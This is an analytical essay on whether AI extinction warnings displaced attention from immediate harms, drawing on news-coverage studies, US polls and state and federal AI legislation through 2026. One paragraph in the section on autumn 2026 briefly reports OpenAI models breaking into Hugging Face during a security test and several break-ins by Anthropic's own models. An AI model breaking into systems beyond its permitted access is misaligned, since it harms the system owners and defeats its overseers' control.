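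The second explanation is plausible. Reporters who cover a warning look for someone to dispute it, and Grunewald's data on Twitter followers fit that pattern. Advocates who focus on immediate harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before it, and Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan each gained a large number around that time. But follower counts are only a rough measure of interest in the harms, since someone might follow Whittaker because she called extinction a ghost story without becoming more interested in surveillance.

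The first surge clearly didn't cause interest in immediate harms to collapse. However, several other topics could have been displaced by as much as Grunewald estimated for copyright without the change being detectable in his data.

The surge may also have reached fewer people than it seemed at the time. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letter, the statement and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. This is compatible with Grunewald's finding of a sharp rise, because he measured each subject against its own usual variation, and a tiny increase from near zero can be large on that scale. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. In this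 record, public interest in regulation rose more after reports of immediate harm to children than after any of the extinction warnings.

### What the news covers

The broadest count suggests that extinction doesn't account for a large part of the news about AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories.

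| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks | 50.6% |
| – of which economic, such as job loss | 25.3% |
| – of which deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| – of which privacy | 13.6% |
| – of which discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child-abuse imagery | 8.3% |
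| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

For every article that mentioned an existential risk, three to four mentioned an economic one and nearly two mentioned discrimination. Existential risk got the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at around 9%, and the least in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

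The count has some problems. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and dead links, so newspapers that charge for access are probably underrepresented. GPT-4o was also a mediocre classifier. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 14.6% of the 1,060 labels the researchers checked by hand were plainly wrong.

Because of these errors, Allaham and colleagues reported only the six of twelve categories that GPT-4o identified reliably enough. They dropped "structure and power", the category closest to the corporate power that Whittaker said the warnings were hiding. The study shows that extinction did not overshadow job loss or bias, but it doesn't measure how often reporters wrote about a handful of companies controlling the technology.

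*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period but uses different categories. GPT-4o scored 0.90, much better than in the first study. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harms, 31.1% malicious use, 20.2% discrimination or toxic content, and 20.0% failures and limitations of AI systems. The last category includes both extinction and chatbots with weak safeguards, so the 20.0% can't be compared with the 7.2% above. The two samples come from the same news database and must share many articles, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

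It does show that a count of topics can hide a disagreement about what the topic is. When writing about failures of AI systems, left-leaning American outlets tended to describe software that doesn't work well enough, while right-leaning outlets tended to describe software so capable that it might wipe out humankind. "Discrimination" included mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour in left-leaning outlets, and chatbots biased against conservatives in right-leaning ones. Readers of both kinds of outlet could see plenty of stories about AI bias and still come away with very different ideas of what a law on it should do.

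Neither study settles the distraction hypothesis, because both pool nearly three years of coverage. An overall share of 7% could mean 2% in a quiet month and 30% in May 2023, when any distraction would have happened. The shares also don't account for prominence, so a front-page warning counts the same as a paragraph in the business section. The categories in the first study add up to 115%, so some articles mentioned more than one kind of risk. A more useful figure, which the data could still provide, would be how many of the roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk also mentioned jobs or bias.

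### Concern about extinction, 2023 to 2026

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI in many ways, and the results depend heavily on the wording. The best series uses the same question each time, about how concerned people are that AI will wipe out humanity. The polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults this question on 3 April 2023, in the early weeks of the first surge. It repeated the question that November, after the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley Park summit. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the result from a year later.

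| Date | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The warnings of May 2023 had no visible effect on answers to this question. Concern was slightly lower six months after the statement than two months before it, and by the end of 2024 it had fallen by ten points. Growing fear of extinction would therefore be unlikely to explain any loss of interest in bias or job loss during these 20 months. Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict such a decline in concern about a danger that frightens people and then fails to materialise.

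Concern about AI ending humanity has since recovered, at least on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives the figure barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups were well above the national figure of 36% from late 2024. Much of the increase probably came before the second surge. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 adults already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

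Figures like these are hard to combine into a longer trend when the polls ask different questions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. That is higher than the 53% from the previous October, but some or all of the gap could come from the question, since a person can see a moderate risk of something they consider unlikely.

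Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data compares five surveys of attitudes to AI and excludes polls that let people sign themselves up. As a warning, he cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

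All five of the surveys Roser kept found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In Pew's, which has the longest history, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one (52% to 9%), though Pew had slightly changed the wording in between. So concern about AI in general grew a great deal during the years when extinction warnings became common. Only one of the five surveys, an Ipsos poll from October 2026, took place after the second surge began, and it has no earlier version for comparison.

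### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026).

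The story was unusual because Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, did so within hours, in a post that had 40 million views. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected warnings that nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, had made within 72 hours. By the evening of 9 September, Coxon was on CNN, Hinton was on the BBC, and the story was leading the headlines and cable news. Forlini, who covers AI, thought it might be the first such warning to reach the general public. Her evidence included a post by the singer Sheryl Crow and a question from a friend, an arts reporter, about "the impending AI apocalypse".

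The surge that began on 8 September would be a much better test of the distraction hypothesis than the spring of 2023, because it was bigger and its start date is known. Yet no one seems to have published a count of news stories or searches about jobs, children, data centres or biased software for the weeks before and after that date. Neither the critics who complained that autumn that extinction was taking attention from these subjects nor their opponents offered one.

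Individual articles suggest that warnings about extreme risk could have drawn attention either to other AI issues or away from them. *Scientific American*'s *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) used Coxon's resignation to discuss present-day computer security. Its sources argued that past break-ins justified better security practices, whatever one thinks about superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combined the poll result with a complaint about the industry's "corruption" in one headline. Both are examples of issue attraction, since they presented the companies' conduct to readers interested in extinction risk. Other editors presumably dropped stories about subjects such as hiring software that week to make room for Coxon, but without a count, nobody can say which effect was more common.

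### Did other worries shrink?

The polls come closer to a before-and-after comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. It also repeated a question from March on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

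| Poll | More harm than good in daily life |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% |
| March 2026 | 55% |
| September 2026 | 53% |

The two-point fall is within the margin of error, so the figure did not clearly change. By BMJ's argument, news about extinction should have made everyday harms look trivial and lowered the figure. If worry had instead spread from extinction to everything else, the figure should have risen.

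A critic could argue from the table that the warnings slowed the growth of concern about AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share who expected more harm rose by 11 points in the year to March. At that pace it would have reached about 61% by September, so the warnings may have reduced the rise by eight points. Comparing the result with the earlier trend is the right approach, but a line through two polls is a very poor forecast. Opinion rarely moves in one direction at a steady speed, and the slowdown could have happened in May, four months before anyone had heard of Coxon.

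Polls that repeated identical questions about individual harms run only to March 2026, but they show that worry about work was rising fast before the second surge. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026) reports that the share who feared for their own job grew from 21% to 30%, and that 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Concern about extinction probably also grew over much of the same period, judging by the YouGov results.

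Americans were still concerned in mid-September that AI might take jobs, according to a poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026). They were also hopeful about scientific advances, and wanted to slow development without stopping it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People could give these answers because they fear for their jobs or for the human species, so the answers don't show which concern is behind them.

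Quinnipiac also asked people to choose which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. In a month when runaway AI was widely covered in the news, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Hoes and Gilardi's separate ratings could not show this kind of ranking. The result suggests that the surge did not make rogue AI the top AI danger for most people. However, "harm to humanity" implies harm on a large scale, so people who chose humans may have been thinking of engineered viruses more than of fraud or surveillance. Without an earlier version of the question, we also can't tell whether the share choosing AI agents was lower in August.

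### One person, two worries

Fear of extinction and worry about immediate harms can both rise nationally even when different people are responsible for each rise. To test for a finite pool of worry, we need to know whether the same people hold both concerns.

The totals do limit how separate the two groups can be. In a survey that YouGov reported by March 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, and 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. Because these add up to 125%, at least 25% of Americans must hold both concerns, or about 61% of those concerned about extinction. The next table gives the minimum overlap for four of the harms in the survey.

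| Concern about technology's effect on | All adults | Minimum among people who fear extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 83% | 59% |
| Children's development | 79% | 49% |
| Government surveillance | 76% | 41% |

The question was about technology in general, not just AI. Still, for most people who fear extinction, that fear can't have replaced older worries about misinformation and privacy, which would be the simplest form of distraction.

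Polls could test for a weaker form of distraction, in which people who fear extinction are less likely to worry about misinformation. If the two worries were unrelated, 84% of the people who fear extinction would also worry about misinformation, the same share as among all respondents. A lower figure, such as 65%, would mean that the worries compete, and a higher one, such as 95%, would mean that they go together. Pollsters already have the individual answers needed to calculate this figure and would only need to publish one more table. That table would have the same weakness as the Ukrainian survey on war and weather, because a generally anxious person will say yes to both questions whether or not one worry leads to the other.

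Polling by political group hints that fear of extinction does not crowd out worry about jobs. Liberals account for the rise in fear of extinction since 2023, and Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs, according to the title of Pew's report on its June 2026 survey. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If people had a finite pool of worry, the part of the electorate that became more afraid of extinction would be less worried about work than the rest.

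This split seems to be new. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that studies psychology and decision-making, asked Americans about 16 concerns over AI. Political alignment had no significant effect on their overall level of worry, and demographic characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation. If AI has become a partisan subject since then, party loyalty could be raising all of these concerns together among Democrats, even if extinction warnings have done nothing to raise the others.

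People also seem able to fear several catastrophes at once. In a 2023 survey about nine possible causes of human extinction, YouGov found that one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about every one of them, from nuclear weapons to alien invasion. AI was not especially prominent on the list, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. Frequent users of AI tools were far more likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity than people who never used them (63% against 37%), which is evidence against the idea that the fear is mostly due to ignorance of the technology.

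### High concern, low salience

These figures all measure concern, but displacement is more likely to show up in salience, meaning how important people consider AI relative to other issues. Concern and salience can differ widely. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Yet in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and only 31% of Seismic's respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

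People's behaviour fits the low ranking better than the high concern. In the Yahoo News poll, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles describes someone who reads about a one-in-ten chance of extinction and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email.

If hardly anyone considered AI a leading problem in 2025, warnings about extinction could not have distracted many people from AI's immediate harms, because few people had put those harms first. Zhu's model implies the same, with most of the new attention coming from subjects such as war and prices.

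Second, a low rank for "AI" understates how much some immediate harms matter to the public. A respondent who names unemployment or mental health as the most important problem may be thinking of jobs lost to AI or a child's use of a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people see AI as one of a wider set of forces that make life harder and less secure. Job loss and harm to children can therefore get attention as part of older political issues, which already have ministries, charities and specialist reporters. Existing civil-rights campaigns similarly keep some attention on biased hiring software. Extinction from AI has very little connection to older issues that could keep it under discussion when AI drops out of the news.

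People can also be concerned about a harm that gets very little news coverage. According to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment in 2025. In Allaham and colleagues' global sample, which ended the previous autumn, fewer than 2% of articles on AI's negative effects mentioned the environment. Coverage may well have grown since, as data centres spread. Even so, the contrast suggests that people won't necessarily stop caring about a harm because newspapers give it less space.

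It is unclear whether the events of September 2026 made AI a leading public issue. A few months earlier, pollsters at The Argument, an American magazine, had discussed what could change AI's importance to the public, and one of them, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that it would take "a crisis". News outlets covered Coxon's resignation as a crisis, though no disaster accompanied it. Gallup's question on the country's most important problem, which Peng and Zhu used for their sixty-year study, is the obvious place to look for an effect, but no one appears to have used it to compare AI's different dangers before and after September. It would be poorly suited to that comparison, since a person who answers "AI" might be worried about losing their job or about the end of the world.

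### Measuring the autumn of 2026

Even if a count of stories showed that coverage of AI and jobs had doubled between August and October 2026, the warnings would be only one of several possible causes. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. In the week that Coxon resigned, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, and OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, published his own concerns about humanity's future. Companies were also laying people off, and candidates in the midterm elections had good reason to talk about jobs and data centres.

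Some of these events helped to cause the warnings. Coxon told *Wired* that incidents like the Hugging Face breach had spurred him to speak out. Forlini suggests that the same breach, together with worry about data centres and jobs, made the public more willing to listen to him. If she is right, attention to extinction warnings grew partly because people were already upset about AI's effects on their own lives. A simple correlation between news about immediate harms and news about extinction would not show which influenced the other.

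Comparing the four days before 8 September with the four days after it would remove some of the confusion, because layoffs and election campaigns change over months and can't explain a difference between the two periods. Researchers could run Allaham and colleagues' method on a fixed set of newspapers and count each day's stories on jobs, children, data centres and bias, noting which also mentioned extinction. If the number of stories on bias fell that week while total AI coverage rose sharply, that would be good evidence of displacement in the news. The count would have to continue for a few months, because editors may only have postponed some stories. It would also have to include subjects outside AI.

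The best way to measure changes in opinion is to ask the same people the same questions before and after, as Evensen and colleagues did for the pandemic. Any pollster who interviewed a panel about AI in the summer of 2026 could still reinterview it, and should ask people to rank AI's dangers as well as rate them. Because these interviews would now come months after the surge, they would show only its lasting effects.

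None of this would show what the autumn would have been like if Coxon had resigned quietly. Researchers could get closer by borrowing from Eisensee and Strömberg, who used the Olympics to find disasters that lost coverage for reasons unrelated to their severity. Some extinction warnings must have come out on days when a hurricane or an election result filled the news, and others on quiet days. If stories about biased software or chatbots and children got less coverage after warnings that were widely reported than after equally serious ones that weren't, the warnings would be the likely cause. The comparison would have to start a few days after the warnings, once the competing news had left the front page, because that news would also take space from these stories.

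## What legislatures and governments took up

If extinction warnings crowd out action on immediate harms, the effect should appear in legislatures. Unlike poll respondents, who can say they worry about every danger on a list, legislatures can't act on every danger at once, because each bill needs a committee hearing, staff analysis, amendments and a vote in each chamber before the session ends. Yet most kinds of law on immediate harms have multiplied since 2023. The main exception is broad laws against discrimination by software, and the warnings are not the most likely reason those failed.

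### A short calendar

Most American law on AI comes from the states. Congress held hearings and drafted bills on AI, privacy and children's online safety but passed very few of the bills, according to *State Lawmakers Pass More Than 200 Tech Policy Laws in 2024*, from NYU's Center on Technology Policy. Most state legislatures finish their work by July, and Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* lists 34 states that were studying AI in 2025, only 10 of them through a standing committee. On average, fewer than 15% of state bills become law, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws*.

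A committee chair who schedules a hearing on superintelligence has to leave something else off the agenda. That could be a bill on hiring software, but it could also be one on farm vehicles.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined what state officials say about AI, using the reports of 18 state committees. The reports emphasised benefits more than risks across the economy, and their discussion of risks was often brief and vague. These officials seem to have had the opposite imbalance to the one Mollick complained of, in which talk of the apocalypse leaves too little debate about what AI could do for schools and health care. In these reports, enthusiasm for AI probably crowded out discussion of its immediate harms more than fear of extinction did.

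### Washington and Bletchley Park, 2023

On 30 October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that month that talk of existential risk diverts "legislative attention", called the order "quite comprehensive".

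The order shows that officials had not forgotten immediate harms, but a long document can cover many issues without ranking them. Staff time at the agencies that had to carry it out was more limited than space in the document, and the text doesn't show how staff divided that time. President Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending its rules on both bias and frontier models (the most capable AI systems of the day).

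A summit can cover fewer topics than an executive order. At the UK's AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned extreme dangers. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups had already called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They said it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

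The organisers had explained in advance that they did not want to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own government. A country can pass a law on hiring software by itself, but a model that can help to make a pathogen is a danger to every country.

This reply depends on how well the domestic processes work. Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers the sharing of intimate deepfakes, became law a week before the summit. But the government announced no general AI bill when it set out its programme for Parliament a week after the summit.

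The clearest narrowing of a remit came later, at the AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched at the summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child-abuse imagery, which are immediate harms, as bias is. The government cited national security, but its mention of free speech suggests that it also wanted to avoid a political argument. Still, the institute was easier to narrow in this way because it had begun with extreme risks rather than discrimination.

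### What the states passed

No single count covers state AI laws by subject from 2023 to 2026, and the organisations that track these laws define them differently. For 2024, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState.ai, reports 99 laws, while Migineishvili and colleagues cite 131. The first two rows of the next table use MultiState.ai's figures. The number of bills for 2026 comes from *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, which lobbies for startups. The number of laws for 2026 comes from Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

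| Year | AI bills introduced | AI laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 | 109 by 1 July |

In 2025 the number of bills rose by 91% but the number of laws by only 45%. In 2026 legislators introduced still more bills, but by Brennen's count they had enacted slightly fewer laws by July than the 121 enacted a year earlier. Legislatures appear to be near the limit of how many bills they can pass, since any legislator can introduce a bill but the number that pass grows slowly. Shorter election-year sessions and federal threats could also explain the lower figure for 2026.

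If AI legislation is close to a limit, the mix of subjects matters more. MultiState.ai found that 67 of the 144 AI laws from 2025, or 46%, dealt with deepfakes, while two dealt with extreme risks from frontier models. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills from that year that could affect private companies. It left out changes to criminal law, so its figures miss many of the bills on deepfakes.

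| Subject of bill, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| High-risk and automated decisions | 11.7% |
| Generative AI | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| AI safety | 5.4% |
| Chatbots | 3.8% |
| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |

Even if every bill in the "AI safety" category were about catastrophe, extreme risks would account for 8.3% of the total, a smaller share than employment.

In 2025, only California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. In the first half of 2026, state legislators introduced more than 100 such bills and enacted 14, six in Democratic-controlled states and eight in Republican-controlled states. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) uses a narrower definition and counts 12 states with these laws by September. Most of the new laws require warnings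 that the chatbot is not human and safeguards against self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

State legislatures also spent that year on data centres, which Lennard gave as an example of a neglected subject. For 15 years state laws on data centres had done little except grant tax breaks. By July 2026 legislatures had enacted 28 new laws, many of which gave states more control over where data centres get their water or who pays for their electricity.

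None of this proves that the warnings took nothing away from other AI debates. Interest in AI was already rising, and states might have passed even more laws on chatbots or hiring without the warnings. Comparing states helps a little. If laws on extreme risk take time away from other AI laws, the states that passed them should have done less on other AI issues. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the only three states with such laws. By the end of 2025, California had taken 38 major actions on AI of any kind, the most of any state, followed by Texas with 16 and New York and Illinois with 15 each.

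California and New York are large states whose legislators sit for much of the year, so they have more time for every subject. Displacement would be easier to find in a state with a session of a few months. But only a handful of other states have introduced similar frontier bills, so other AI bills there have had little to compete with.

Counting laws also gives a paragraph added to the criminal code the same weight as a bill that takes two years to negotiate. A bill on frontier AI may take up a far larger share of a committee's time than of the total count. Hearing hours and amendment counts would be better measures, and legislatures publish the records needed to compile them.

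### Three sessions in California and New York

California's 2024 Senate Bill 1047 was the first major state bill about catastrophic risk from AI. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have made them liable for disasters they had not taken reasonable care to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size regardless of whether they were used for sensitive decisions.

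The next table lists the main bills on extreme risk alongside other bills from the same year. The source for the 2024 laws on immediate harms is a bulletin by the law firm Taft.

| State and year | Extreme risk | Immediate harms: became law | Immediate harms: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed | Digital replicas of performers, AI robocalls, reports of sexual deepfakes | Discrimination by automated systems |
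| California, 2025 | SB 53, signed | Companion chatbots | Automated firing, children's access to chatbots |
| New York, 2025 | RAISE Act, signed | Companion chatbots, artificial performers in advertisements | |

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, but signed 17 other bills on generative AI in a month. A bill against AI discrimination failed in the legislature after amendments had narrowed it to employment. SB 1047 took up legislators' time that summer and may have made the discrimination bill harder to pass, but the amendments suggest there was a dispute over how much the discrimination bill itself should cover.

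The critics have a better example from the following year. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation* dates SB 53 to 29 September 2025. The law is milder than SB 1047 and requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Within two weeks Newsom vetoed two bills on immediate harms: the No Robo Bosses Act, on automated discipline and firing, and the LEAD for Kids Act, on children's access to companion chatbots. Someone could conclude that approving SB 53 made him less willing to antagonize the technology industry again.

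He said the first bill was too broad and the second might in effect ban children from using chatbots. On the day he vetoed the second bill, he signed a weaker law on companion chatbots. He also signed Assembly Bill 316, which stops companies from arguing in court that an AI caused the harm autonomously. This law addresses Ball's complaint that stories of machines "gone rogue" let companies escape blame. The legislature passed it in the same session as a law on frontier risk.

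SB 1047 influenced later laws even though Governor Newsom vetoed it. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models, and legislators used their report in writing SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations brought it close to SB 53. Illinois adopted the same outline in 2026 and added yearly outside audits. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier bills, supported the one in Illinois. This is the kind of spillover Kingdon described, but so far it has mostly been from one frontier AI law to another.

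### The retreat from discrimination law

The record looks most like displacement in the case of broad laws against discrimination by algorithms. Colorado passed the first such law in 2024. It required risk management and impact assessments for software that makes important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Legislators elsewhere introduced dozens of similar bills in 2025, and all of them failed, according to Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*. On 14 May 2026 Colorado replaced its law, which had never taken effect, with one based on notifying the people affected. Brennen calls it a "near total collapse".

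Over the same two years, the number of frontier AI laws rose from zero to three. A critic could reasonably suspect that legislators who wanted to be seen regulating AI passed frontier laws instead of the other kind.

Accounts of the collapse give other causes. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups warned that broad rules would stifle innovation, and that critics compared the rules to the European Union's AI Act. Brennen and colleagues attribute part of the shift to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. In Colorado, opponents sued to overturn the law, the federal Department of Justice joined them, and a court paused enforcement.

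The pattern across states also fits poorly with the idea that laws on frontier AI displaced bills on algorithmic discrimination. Only California and New York passed frontier laws in 2025, but discrimination bills also failed in states without one, such as Virginia and Connecticut. New York has since done more than any other state to revive broad discrimination legislation. In June 2026 its Senate sent the Assembly a bill that targets algorithmic discrimination and requires independent audits. California's legislature also passed a bill in 2026 on biased software used in medical decisions.

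Connecticut is the closest example of frontier AI rules replacing a broader AI law. Its legislators tried twice to pass a broad law on developers and users of high-risk AI. In 2026 they instead passed Senate Bill 5, which sets rules for chatbots and young people, creates a scheme for testing products under relaxed rules, and protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers. But the Senate had already cut the earlier bill to little more than transparency requirements in 2025, before the frontier clause appeared. This order of events suggests that the new provisions did not cause legislators to drop the broader rules.

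Connecticut's bill suggests that rules on immediate harms can help frontier rules pass. The state adopted one narrow protection for whistleblowers, but not the risk assessments or incident reports that California and New York require of frontier developers. The protection was part of a bill whose rules on children had bipartisan support across the country, and it might have been harder to pass alone.

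### The fight over preemption

Since 2025 the biggest threat to state laws on AI's immediate harms has been preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Preemption has also threatened state laws on frontier AI.

- In mid-2025 Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate rejected it.
- That November, House leaders tried to attach similar language to the annual defence bill, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. Opponents in both parties defeated that as well.
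- In December Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look at withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026 the White House published the framework that it wanted Congress to enact.
- In June two representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act.

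Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus* that the White House named Colorado's discrimination law and New York's RAISE Act together as examples of "woke" state laws. That gave supporters of the two laws a common opponent. Brennen and colleagues think the push for a moratorium also spurred several Democratic states to act. Their main example is the RAISE Act, which might otherwise have been weaker or come later.

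Trump's December order told federal officials to leave some subjects alone, including child safety and data centres. States then shifted towards those two subjects. Both would have attracted attention anyway, as Brennen points out, but the order made them safer to regulate. Discrimination and frontier risk were not on the list, and both did worse in the first half of 2026. Legislation on discrimination collapsed, while legislation on frontier risk advanced slowly in a few Democratic states. The same federal pressure appears to have held both back. If they had mainly been competing with each other, one should have gained from the other's losses.

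The Obernolte–Trahan draft shows how a law on extreme risk could directly displace laws on immediate harms. The 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In a bargain like this, supporters of the freeze would accept the extreme-risk provision to get it. This could displace state laws even if extreme risk took no attention or committee time away from other harms.

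House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also opposed the draft because it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Safety groups, then, did not all accept frontier audits in exchange for the freeze, and established civil-liberties groups did not accept the trade either. One of these, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Their main opponent was the industry, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the Computer & Communications Industry Association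 as leading the campaign for a single national standard.

In late November 2026 Congress was still considering a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. A floor on frontier risk would leave state laws on chatbots and hiring in place, while a ceiling, which forbids states to go further, could remove them, depending on which laws it covered. For people who work on immediate harms, the choice between a floor and a ceiling probably matters more than how often politicians mention extinction.

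### Federal action in 2026

The federal government has also moved towards addressing extreme risks. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

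This agenda is much narrower than that of Biden's 2023 order, but the dates don't fit the idea that frontier risk pushed out bias and privacy. Trump had revoked the order's protections 17 months earlier, when his administration was also dismantling rules for AI developers that it considered barriers to innovation. The administration later took up frontier risk again for reasons of national security, but did not restore the protections on bias and privacy.

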